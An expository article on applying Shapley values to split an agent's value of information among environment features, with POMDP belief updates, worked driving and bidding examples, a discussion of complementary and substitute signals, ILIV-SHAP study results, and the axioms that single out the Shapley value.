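# Using Shapley values to divide an agent's value of information among the features of its environment

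## Agents that act on incomplete information, and the problem of dividing credit

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a driving system or a program that runs a power grid. Most agents have to choose without all the relevant information. A car at a junction may be unable to detect whether the lane behind a parked van is clear, and its expected performance would be better with that information. The size of that improvement is the agent's value of information. When several facts are missing, we can ask how much each would contribute to the improvement. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint gain among those who produced it, gives one answer. Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual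 Information* and tested the result on a real autonomous car.

### Decisions taken step by step

The usual model of such an agent begins with the state, a description of everything about the world at one moment that affects what can happen next. A state consists of features, which are single variables such as the colour of a traffic light, whether a lane is clear, or how fast the car is moving. At each step the agent takes an action. The world then passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a number its designers assigned to that action in that state. In the driving models of Mahmud and colleagues, collisions and near misses carry large penalties, and the car has an incentive to cross the junction quickly. If the agent can always see the whole state, the model is a Markov decision process.

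Rewards add up over time, and later ones usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from the present step onward is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that, so dawdling has a price even where nobody penalises it. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out, the discounted sum also equals what the agent would collect on average, without any discounting, if the run had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

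A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it knows. Because chance affects every step, one policy can produce many returns from the same starting point. The expected return is the average of these returns, weighted by probability. Solving the model means finding a policy that maximizes the expected return.

### Acting on a belief

Kaelbling and colleagues introduce partial observability with a robot that has to find its way around an office building. It sometimes overshoots when it turns, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. If it reacted only to its latest reading, it would do the same thing in all the places that look alike. To do better, it has to remember what it has done and seen, and use that to work out where it probably is.

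The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for this situation. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards described above, and adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the action just taken and the resulting state. The agent receives observations but never the state, so it maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

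A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how an observation changes a belief. A robot is in a row of four squares, and the third is the goal. It can recognise the goal when it stands there, but the other three squares look the same to it. It begins with equal probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It then tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west. A move into the wall at either end leaves it where it was.

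Before the robot looks, the probability that it is in square 1 is 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 ≈ 0.067, because it can be there only if the move failed from square 1 or square 2. The probability is 0.3 for square 2, which it reaches if the move succeeded from square 1, and 0.3 for square 4, where it stays if it started there and pushed against the wall. The remaining 0.333 is the probability that it is at the goal, square 3. The robot then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out square 3. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives the new belief (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another eastward move with no sight of the goal, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736), and the robot is probably against the eastern wall.

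The general rule is Bayes' theorem with a step of movement inside it:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o on arriving in s′. The divisor only makes the new probabilities sum to 1. A belief computed in this way already contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the present state. The agent therefore loses nothing by letting its policy depend on the belief alone, and its expected return becomes a function of the belief:

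V(b) = R(b, π(b)) + γ Σ Pr(b′ | b, π(b)) V(b′)

with π for the policy, R for the expected immediate reward, and the sum running over the beliefs that may come next.

A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Waiting at a junction delays a car but also gives its sensors more time to observe, and someone who sees only the stationary car cannot tell which effect the policy is meant to achieve. Mahmud and colleagues set out to separate information-driven from goal-driven behaviour. Uncertainty also tends to reduce an agent's long-run reward directly, because an agent whose belief is spread over many states cannot fit its action to the true one.

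### Missing information and used information

A feature attribution assigns each feature a number that measures how much it accounts for some result. Machine learning researchers mostly compute attributions for predictions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a film's rating from its genre, length and cast. An attribution would divide the difference between the predicted rating and a baseline among these three features. LIME and SHAP are two well-known attribution methods, and SHAP uses Shapley values.

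Attribution for an agent can address at least two questions. The first is which missing information would help the agent. This applies to features the agent cannot see, or sees badly, and each is scored by a gain in expected return. The second is which available information the agent uses, measured by how much its actions or returns depend on each feature it observes. A feature can score high on one question and zero on the other at the same moment.

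Mahmud and colleagues describe such a moment from a test drive in city traffic with a safety driver on board. The developers' display places a question mark over each feature, and the mark grows more opaque as the value of information about that feature rises. While the car waited at a red light, no mark appeared, because the car had an accurate estimate of the colour. When the light turned green, the car stayed where it was and a bright question mark appeared over the light, because the estimate had not yet been updated. Fainter marks appeared on an oncoming vehicle, which would matter once the car had passed the light.

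Suppose the car is certain that the light is red, that the light has a one in ten chance of turning green at each step, and that it then stays green. The camera reports the right colour four times in five. The reward is 1 for crossing on green, −10 for crossing on red, and 0 for waiting. The light changes and the camera reports green. This raises the car's belief in green from 0.1 to (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31. The expected reward for going now is 0.31 × 1 − 0.69 × 10, or about −6.6, so the car waits. Being told the true colour would be worth 0.31 × 1 = 0.31 on average, because the car would go if the light were green and wait if it were red. One step earlier, when the car was certain of red, the same information would have been worth nothing. A second and a third green report raise the belief to 0.71 and then 0.92. Counting only the present step, going is better than waiting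 once the belief passes 10/11, about 0.91, so the car goes after the third report.

For the same car, an attribution of used information should give the light a large share during the red phase. The car stood still because the light was red, and if the light had been hidden from it and its policy left unchanged, it might well have driven off. Telling the car the colour during that phase had zero value, because it already had that information. Once the light has changed, telling the car becomes valuable, while the car is acting on an out-of-date estimate and one doubtful camera report. An engineer would therefore be wrong to read the blank display during the red phase as a sign that the light had nothing to do with the stop.

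### Features as players in a game

When several features are missing, the gains from revealing each one alone need not add up to the gain from revealing them all, so crediting each feature with its separate gain may not account for the total. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), demonstrates this with two statistically independent facts.

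A company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Knowing neither number, the company does best to bid 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 9/32. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by only 1/96. Learning the rivals' lowest bid would raise it by 27/96, since the company could bid just below it. Learning both would raise it by 29/96, which is 1/96 more than the two separate gains combined. A company that knows only its cost can do no more than adjust its bid, but one that also knows the rivals' lowest bid can win the contract exactly when that bid exceeds its cost. The problem is how to divide the credit for this extra gain between the two facts.

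Game theorists describe such situations as coalitional games, which have a set of players and a characteristic function v that measures what each set of players achieves together. Here the players are features, and v(C) is the rise in expected return when the agent learns the true values of the features in the set C. The marginal contribution of feature i to C is the change when i joins, v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C). This contribution depends on which features are already in the set. In the bidding problem, the company's cost contributes 1/96 to the empty set and 2/96 to the set that contains the rivals' bid.

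The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging. Let the features join one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and take the mean over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n features, and Pᵢ is the set of features that come before i in the order at hand. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For the bidding problem there are only two orders:

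| Order of revealing | Own cost adds | Rivals' lowest bid adds |
|---|---|---|
| Own cost, then rivals' bid | 1/96 | 28/96 |
| Rivals' bid, then own cost | 2/96 | 27/96 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5/96 | 27.5/96 |

The two shares sum to 29/96, and averaging splits the extra 1/96 evenly. Whether an even split is right depends on the axioms behind the formula, which no other way of sharing satisfies.

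An example with three players shows why it helps to average over orders. Beechey and colleagues describe a parliament of 100 seats in which parties A and B hold 49 each, party C holds 2, and a vote passes by simple majority. Any two parties can pass the vote together, but none can pass it alone, so v is 1 for every set of two or three parties and 0 otherwise. In each of the six possible orders, the second party to arrive creates the majority. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats. Adding one party to an empty chamber doesn't change the result, and neither does removing one party from the full chamber. A test that looked only at these single additions or removals would therefore give all three parties zero credit. The same can happen with missing features when any two of them are enough to settle a decision but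 one is not.

### Where the idea comes from

Howard wanted a measure of information that took account of what was at stake, whereas Claude Shannon's information theory depends only on probabilities. Howard observed that if losing all one's assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, the theory assigns the same amount of information to both. He proposed measuring the value of information by the increase in expected profit that it makes possible. Lloyd Shapley had published his value in 1953 as a way to assess a player's position in a game. According to package documentation on R-universe, Karl Johan Åström described the general POMDP framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it before Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra adapted it for artificial intelligence.

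Before 2024, research on active sensing had used ideas close to the value of information, mostly to decide which observations were worth making. Other researchers had explained the choices of planning systems by changing one factor of the state for a single step and examining the effect on expected return. Mahmud and colleagues used the value of information as the characteristic function and applied Shapley's formula to it. Their method can also reveal features for several steps in a row.

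Work on used information developed separately, in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its policy from the rewards it receives. From 2019 onward, researchers applied Shapley values to learned controllers for traffic signals, power-grid emergencies and robotic manipulation. Beechey and colleagues object that these applications often left it unclear whether they were explaining the agent's behaviour, its results or its predictions. Their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), defines a separate game for each. The same three researchers introduced it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in 2025. The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to estimate them.

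## The value of information as a total to be divided

Before we can divide the value of information, we need a number for every set of features. In the simplest case, the agent makes one decision and receives one reward, so its expected return is the expected reward of the action it picks.

### One decision, with and without the facts

Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. An agent that has only its belief does best to choose the action with the highest average reward over the states it might be in:

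V(∅) = maxₐ E[ r(s, a) ]

Suppose instead that someone tells the agent the true values of the features in a set C before it chooses. It updates its belief by Bayes' theorem and picks the best action for the belief it now holds. Nobody can say beforehand which values the agent will hear, so its expected reward is an average over all of them:

V(C) = Σ Pr(c) × maxₐ E[ r(s, a) | c ]

The sum runs over every combination of values c that the features in C might take. The value of information is the difference v(C) = V(C) − V(∅). This gain comes entirely from the agent being able to choose a separate action for each c, rather than one action for all of them.

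The probabilities Pr(c) come from the agent's own belief. Mahmud and colleagues average over the belief in the same way when they define the value of information for sequential decisions. The result is therefore the gain the agent expects given its belief, and this estimate can be badly wrong if the belief is mistaken. For example, an agent that is wrongly certain a lane is clear will assign zero value to checking it.

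### The two-lane example

A car is waiting to cross two lanes, X and Y, and cannot see either. Lane X is clear with probability 0.8 and lane Y with probability 0.5, independently of each other. Going is worth +10 if both lanes are clear and −10 otherwise, and waiting is worth 0.

With no information, the probability that both lanes are clear is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and going has an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The car waits, so V(∅) = 0.

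Suppose the car learns only about lane X. If X is blocked, the car waits. If X is clear, Y is still equally likely to be clear or blocked, so going has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. This is no better than waiting, so v({X}) = 0.

Learning only about lane Y is worth more. Half the time, Y is blocked and the car waits. The other half, going has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The average is 0.5 × 6, so v({Y}) = 3.

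If the car learns about both lanes, it goes exactly when both are clear. This happens with probability 0.4 and pays 10, so v({X, Y}) = 4. With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them:

| Order of revealing | X adds | Y adds |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0 | 4 |
| Y, then X | 1 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Lane X gets some credit even though knowing about it alone is worth nothing. If the car knows only that Y is clear, it will go, and one time in five X will be blocked. The chance that Y is clear and X is blocked is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so avoiding a loss of 10 in that case is worth 1. The car gains this 1 only if it knows about both lanes, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them, as its axioms require. Scoring each lane by what knowing about it alone is worth would give X 0 and Y 3, leaving 1 unassigned. Scoring each by what the car would lose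 if it knew only about the other lane would give X 1 and Y 4, which exceeds the total by 1.

There is another way to see where these numbers come from. The only thing that matters to the car is the probability p that both lanes are clear, and its best expected reward at any p is

G(p) = max(0, 20p − 10)

G is 0 up to p = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 10 at p = 1. The car starts at p = 0.4. Learning about X moves p to either 0 or 0.5, where G is still 0. Learning about Y moves p to either 0 or 0.8, where G is 6. Learning about both moves p to either 0 or 1. In this problem, information has value only if it can move p above 0.5, because that is where the car's decision changes.

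### Why more information never lowers the total

For an agent that always takes the best action for its belief, v(C) is never negative, and adding a feature to C never lowers it. To prove this, take any set C and any feature i outside it.

Suppose the agent has learned the values c, and let a* be its best action given c. Now it also learns the value x of feature i. It is free to disregard x and take a* anyway, so its best expected reward given c and x is at least the expected reward of a* given c and x. Average both sides over the values that x might take, each weighted by its probability given c. The right-hand side becomes the expected reward of a* given c alone, which is what the agent expected before it heard x. Averaging once more over c gives

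V(C ∪ {i}) ≥ V(C)

Starting from the empty set and adding one feature at a time gives v(C) ≥ 0 for every C. The two sides are equal only if a* remains a best action whatever x turns out to be. This happens when the car learns about lane X alone, since waiting is still a best action.

Chen and Waggoner (2017) prove the same result in *Informational Substitutes* with a function like G. For any fixed action, the expected reward is a straight-line function of the agent's belief. The best expected reward at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so it forms a convex curve, which bends only upward. New information moves the agent to one of several possible beliefs whose average is the old belief, and the average height of a convex curve at several points is never below its height at their average.

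The proof depends on the agent correctly using what it learns. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI system's advice as independent of evidence they already have. Such people can make worse decisions with the advice than without it.

The result implies that every marginal contribution lies between zero and the total v(F), where F is the set of all features, so every Shapley value does too. A feature gets zero only if it adds nothing to any set. When Shapley values are used to attribute a prediction, by contrast, a feature's share can be negative, because the feature can lower the prediction as well as raise it.

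### Complements and substitutes

Two features are complements if knowing both is worth more than the sum of what each is worth alone, and substitutes if knowing both is worth less. The lanes are complements, because 4 is more than 0 + 3. In Howard's bidding problem, the company's own cost and its rivals' lowest bid are also complements.

Chen and Waggoner extend the definition to any number of features. Features are substitutes if the marginal contribution of each one never grows as the agent learns more of the others:

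v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ≥ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) whenever A is contained in B and i is outside B

They are complements if the inequality is reversed for every such A and B. The definition includes the borderline case in which the contributions do not change. Many collections of features satisfy neither condition.

*When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) gives examples of both. An enemy's encrypted messages and the code for reading them are complements, because each is worthless without the other. Two advisers who work from the same sources and always say the same thing are substitutes, because hearing the second adds nothing to hearing the first.

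A car with two identical sensors is an example of the second situation. Suppose each sensor reports without error whether both lanes are clear. Either sensor alone is worth 4, and so is the pair. Whichever sensor comes first in the order adds 4 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 2. This value is a sensor's share of the credit, but an engineer could easily mistake it for the effect of adding or removing one sensor. Installing one in a car that has none gains 4, and removing one from a car that has both loses nothing.

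Redundancy also affects the shares of other features. In the example of the car that can learn about X and Y, adding a third feature that is an exact copy of Y leaves the total at 4. But X now comes after Y or its copy in four of the six possible orders, so its share rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Y and its copy get 1.67 each, or 3.33 together, where Y alone had 3.5. The shares change even though the road is the same and the copy adds no new information, so the division depends partly on how a model's designers divide the state into features.

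Whether features are complements can also depend on the decision the agent faces. Börgers and colleagues call two signals complements only if they are complements in every decision, and note that many pairs of signals then count as neither complements nor substitutes. According to *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (2018), the signals that are complements in every decision are precisely variants of one construction, the exclusive-or of binary signals. In its basic form, the agent has to guess a bit that is 1 when two coin flips differ and 0 when they match. The agent still has even odds of guessing correctly after seeing one flip, but knows the answer after seeing both.

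Chen and Waggoner instead define complements and substitutes relative to a particular decision, and the lanes show why this is useful. If the penalty for going at the wrong time is reduced from 10 to 5 and the probabilities stay the same, going without information has an expected reward of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so the uninformed car goes. Learning about X is now worth 1, learning about Y is worth 2.5, and learning about both is worth 3. Since 3 is less than 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, the lanes have become substitutes. The total has fallen from 4 to 3, yet the Shapley value of X has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Independence between features therefore does not determine whether they are complements or substitutes. Chen and Waggoner show that independent signals are complements when the decision satisfies a smoothness condition, but a decision that switches sharply between two actions need not satisfy it.

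A sharp switch can also produce very strong complements. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a high probability of disease, one flag alone doesn't change the decision and may be worth almost nothing, while two together may be worth a great deal.

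Features can be both partly redundant and partly complementary. Chen and Waggoner construct a case with two signals, each made of two parts. The first parts are identical and reveal one bit, while the second parts reveal another bit only when combined. Suppose the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. Each signal alone raises its expected score by 0.5, and both together raise it by 1. Because the separate values add up to the joint value, someone looking only at the totals would conclude that the signals are unrelated. The signals become substitutes if the first bit is worth slightly more than the second, and complements if it is worth slightly less.

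The distinction matters when an engineer can provide only some of the information. If the features are substitutes, the engineer can add them one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most value, and be guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. This guarantee does not hold for complements. With the two coin flips, neither flip adds anything at the first step, so this method gives the engineer no reason to pick either.

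### ILIV-SHAP: dividing the value of an AI prediction

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) applied the same division to human decisions in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*. They used data from an experiment in which people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. They treated each person's judgment as a piece of information, and calculated how much better a rational decision-maker could do with that judgment plus some of seven features of the video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. They then divided the gain among the features with Shapley values. A flickering face added the most value to the human judgments and the least to the AI model's predictions, which means people were missing useful information that the model had already taken into account.

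In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to explain individual predictions. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their method is called ILIV-SHAP, after "instance-level agent-complementary information value". While ordinary SHAP divides the difference between a model's average prediction and its prediction for a particular instance, ILIV-SHAP divides the payoff that the prediction could add to a decision a person has already made without help.

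For a house price, the calculation starts with a subset of the house's features and finds what the model would predict on average if it had only those. A hypothetical rational decision-maker, who has the person's own guess and treats this partial prediction as the model's real one, then chooses the best estimate. The characteristic function's value for that subset is the estimate's score on the houses for which the model actually makes the prediction being explained, minus the score available from the person's guess alone. The Shapley formula uses the values for all subsets to divide the total among the features.

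A feature can strongly affect a prediction and still get little credit if the person has already taken it into account. In one screen from the study, the absence of a fireplace lowered the predicted price by $13,300, while a feature whose meaning the researchers had disguised lowered it by only $6,200. ILIV-SHAP still ranked the disguised feature first.

The proof that more information never lowers the total does not apply to this method. Guo and colleagues expect the value to rise as more features enter the partial prediction, but the imagined decision-maker takes each partial prediction at face value, and adding a feature can move the partial prediction further from the model's real one. For the same reason, the shares need not add up to the prediction's information value, as Guo and colleagues state. The formula makes them add up to that value minus the value of hearing the model's average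 prediction, which may also mislead.

Their paper also includes a shortcut for ranking many signals, which repeatedly picks the one that adds the most value. They claim that it gives the same order as the Shapley values when the signals are substitutes. A counterexample has two identical sensors, worth 4 whether the agent observes one or both, and an unrelated feature that always adds 3. The shortcut picks one of the sensors first, but the unrelated feature has a Shapley value of 3 and each sensor only 2.

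To test the explanations on people, Guo and colleagues recruited 421 participants in the United States through the platform Prolific. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI model's predictions. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus. The participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had given two of the features meaningless names and rescaled their values so that only a model could use them. One model used all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%, but the six-feature model could add more to what people already knew.

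Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP scored above a threshold. The table gives the average fall in participants' percentage error after they saw the AI model's prediction, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
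| SHAP only | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |

With the six-feature model, people who saw the highlights did about one percentage point better than those who saw SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). With the four-feature model the order reversed, and people who saw the highlights improved least. The paper's abstract reports a reliable benefit from ILIV-SHAP without mentioning this reversal. The order may have reversed because highlights on familiar features led people to count the same evidence twice, though the experiment did not test this.

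The results give weaker support to the claim that the model with more complementary information helps people more. Across all three kinds of explanation, the six-feature model reduced error by 6.24 points and the four-feature model by 5.96, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without the highlights, the four-feature model did slightly better. The study also had no condition that highlighted arbitrary features, so it cannot fully separate the effect of choosing particular features from the effect of drawing attention to any feature. Guo and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because they built the missing information into the task.

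These studies cover only single decisions. A guess about one house has no effect on the next house or on what the participant will learn about it. But a car that waits at a junction changes both its position in traffic and the information it will have a moment later, and ILIV-SHAP has no term for either effect.

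## Which axioms single out the Shapley value

Averaging over orders gives lane X 0.5 and lane Y 3.5, but there are simpler ways to divide the total of 4. The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four particular conditions, or axioms, for every characteristic function.

To see what each axiom does, suppose the state in the two-lane example includes a third feature Z, the colour of a parked car. The colour doesn't affect the reward and is independent of both lanes, so adding Z to a set never changes its value. Thus v({Z}) = 0, v({X, Z}) = 0, v({Y, Z}) = 3 and v({X, Y, Z}) = 4. X and Y add the same amounts as before, wherever Z comes in the order. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for X, 3.5 for Y and 0 for Z.

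### The four axioms

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates the axioms, which date back to Shapley's 1953 paper. They are conditions on a rule φ that assigns each feature i a share φᵢ(v) for any characteristic function v.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the full set of features F:

Σ φᵢ(v) = v(F)

For information, this means that the shares add up to exactly what the agent would gain by learning all the features. In the example, 0.5 + 3.5 + 0 = 4.

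Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that are interchangeable, which means that they add the same amount to every set containing neither of them:

φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C ∪ {j}) for every such C

Under symmetry, a feature's share can depend only on what knowing it adds, not on its name or on which sensor would report it. No two features in the example are interchangeable. Y alone is worth 3, while X and Z alone are worth nothing. X differs from Z because it adds 1 to a car that already knows Y, and Z adds nothing. Symmetry therefore doesn't directly restrict how to divide this total. If the state also contained an exact copy of Y, symmetry would require the two to get equal shares.

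The null-player axiom gives a share of zero to any feature that adds nothing to any set:

φᵢ(v) = 0 if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C) for every C that does not contain i

A null player is a feature that cannot improve the agent's decision, whatever else the agent knows. Z is a null player, but X is not, because it adds 1 to the value of information once the car knows about Y.

Linearity concerns two characteristic functions u and v for the same features. If we multiply them by numbers α and β and add them, set by set, the shares must combine in the same way:

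φᵢ(αu + βv) = α φᵢ(u) + β φᵢ(v)

Changing the scale of a game is the easy case. If the designers double every reward, every value of information doubles, and so do the shares, which become 1, 7 and 0. It is less obvious why anyone would add two different games, and most disagreement about the axioms is over this step.

### What each axiom rules out

Each axiom is necessary, because without it at least one other rule satisfies the remaining three. The table applies four such rules to the example.

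| Rule | X | Y | Z | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | None |
| Equal split among non-null features | 2 | 2 | 0 | Linearity |
| Equal split among all features | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | Null player |
| What each adds in the fixed order X, Y, Z | 0 | 4 | 0 | Symmetry |
| What each is worth alone | 0 | 3 | 0 | Efficiency |

The equal split among non-null features satisfies efficiency, because it distributes the whole 4, and the null-player axiom, because it gives Z nothing. It also satisfies symmetry, because if one of two interchangeable features is null, so is the other. These three axioms therefore do not determine the division.

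An equal split gives each of the n features v(F)/n. This satisfies efficiency and symmetry, and it is linear because doubling v(F) doubles each share, and adding two games adds their totals and therefore their shares. But it fails the null player axiom, which gives no credit to a feature that never adds value. With three features, an equal split gives the colour of a parked car a third of the credit even if knowing the colour never helps the agent.

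The equal split among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it gives a positive share to Z, which contributes nothing. Beechey and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that these three axioms are enough to derive the Shapley value and that "the nullity axiom is a direct consequence of them". The mistake does not affect their results, because the propositions about their own games list all four axioms.

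The fixed order gives Y the whole joint gain because Y comes after X. Frye and colleagues proposed breaking symmetry on purpose by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a feature that merely follows from another gets no credit once its cause is known. A developer who uses this method has to supply the causal knowledge, and different assumptions about causes lead to different shares.

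### Why only one rule is left

The uniqueness proof splits a game into parts, each of which pays off only when the agent knows every feature in some set T. Let d(T) be the size of the part that needs T. We find it by subtracting from v(T) the parts that need only some of the features in T:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(S), summed over the non-empty sets S contained in T but not equal to it

In the example, d({X}) = 0 and d({Y}) = 3. For the two lanes together, d({X, Y}) = 4 − 0 − 3 = 1. Every part that involves Z is 0. So the game is the sum of a part worth 3 to an agent that knows Y and a part worth 1 to an agent that knows both X and Y.

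The axioms leave no choice about how to divide each part. In the part that needs Y alone, X and Z are null players and get nothing, so efficiency gives Y all 3. In the part that needs both lanes, Z is null and the lanes are interchangeable, so X and Y get 0.5 each. Linearity then lets us add the shares from the two parts, which gives 0.5 for X, 3.5 for Y and 0 for Z. The same steps work for any game and lead to the formula

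φᵢ(v) = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over every set T that contains i

where |T| is the number of features in T. At most one rule can therefore satisfy all four axioms.

Averaging marginal contributions over all orders satisfies these axioms. In any single order, the contributions add up to v(F), so their averages do too. A feature that never adds value has an average contribution of zero. If two features are interchangeable, swapping their positions in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. A marginal contribution is a difference between two values of v, so it scales and adds when v does, and so does its average.

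If the axioms apply only to values of information, negative parts are a problem. When the penalty for going at the wrong time is 5, the lanes are substitutes, and their joint part is d({X, Y}) = 3 − 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. This part can't be the value of information in any decision, because that value is never negative for an agent that acts optimally. The proof therefore moves the negative part to the other side of the equation, so that the original game plus a joint part of 0.5 equals a part of 1 that needs only X plus a part of 2.5 that needs only Y. The joint part is split equally, which gives φ(X) + 0.25 = 1 and φ(Y) + 0.25 = 2.5, so X gets 0.75 and Y gets 2.25.

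All the parts are now positive, and each is the value of information in some decision. For example, an agent might have to guess whether a set of coin flips contains an odd number of heads, where knowing all but one of the flips gives it no advantage. The sum of such parts is also a value of information, because one agent can face several unrelated decisions, each depending on a separate aspect of the features. The axioms therefore still single out the Shapley value when we apply them only to values of information.

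Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms single out the Shapley value on monotone games, where adding a feature never lowers the value, but not on strictly monotone games, where adding a feature always raises it. Strictly monotone games have no null players, so the null-player axiom never applies, and splitting the value equally among all features also satisfies the other axioms.

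### Young's alternative to linearity

In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young showed that one condition, called marginality, can replace both linearity and the null-player axiom. Marginality requires that a feature's share depend only on its own marginal contributions. If a feature adds the same amount to each set in one game as in another, it must get the same share in both. The Shapley value is again the only division that satisfies this condition along with efficiency and symmetry.

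In the two-lane game, for example, Z adds nothing to any set. It also adds nothing in a game where every set is worth zero, and in that game all three features are interchangeable and get zero. By marginality, Z gets zero in the two-lane game as well.

Now take a second game that is worth 1 if the agent knows both X and Y, and 0 otherwise. Z again gets 0, and the lanes are interchangeable, so X and Y get 0.5 each. X adds 0 to a set without Y and 1 to a set with Y, just as it does in the two-lane game. X must therefore get 0.5 in the two-lane game too, and efficiency leaves 3.5 for Y. Pintér proves the general case with a similar chain of games, which continues until every feature is interchangeable with every other. He shows that Young's result also holds on strictly monotone games, where Shapley's original axioms are not enough to single out the value.

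*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) states the theorem in two forms, one using marginality and the other using a stronger condition called strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, if a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, its share must be at least as large too. The paper also notes that marginality, efficiency and symmetry together imply the null-player axiom, so Beechey and colleagues' remark about nullity would have been correct with marginality in place of linearity.

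Giving each lane 2 violates marginality. Suppose that Y alone became worth 5 rather than 3, while the extra gain from adding X stayed at 1. The total would be 6, and an equal split would raise X's share from 2 to 3, although learning about X would be no more useful than before. Under the Shapley value, X would keep its 0.5 and Y would get 5.5.

Efficiency is still essential in Young's version. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) points out that the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every set, also satisfies marginality. However, its shares need not add up to the total.

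### What linearity means for information

Linearity has a natural meaning when an agent faces different situations at different times. Suppose the car makes half its trips with the usual beliefs about the two lanes and the other half in a quiet hour, when X is certainly clear and Y is clear nine times in ten. In the quiet hour, the car's expected reward without information is 8. Learning about Y raises this to 9 and learning about X adds nothing, so the shares are 0 for X and 1 for Y.

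Averaged over all trips, learning about X alone is worth 0, learning about Y alone is worth 2, and learning about both is worth 2.5. The Shapley values of this average game are 0.25 for X and 2.25 for Y. We get the same numbers by averaging the shares from the two kinds of trip. A developer can therefore compute shares at many starting beliefs and report the averages, which correctly divide the average value of information. Beechey and colleagues describe a similar use in machine learning, where a feature's contribution to a model's average loss is the average of its contributions at individual inputs.

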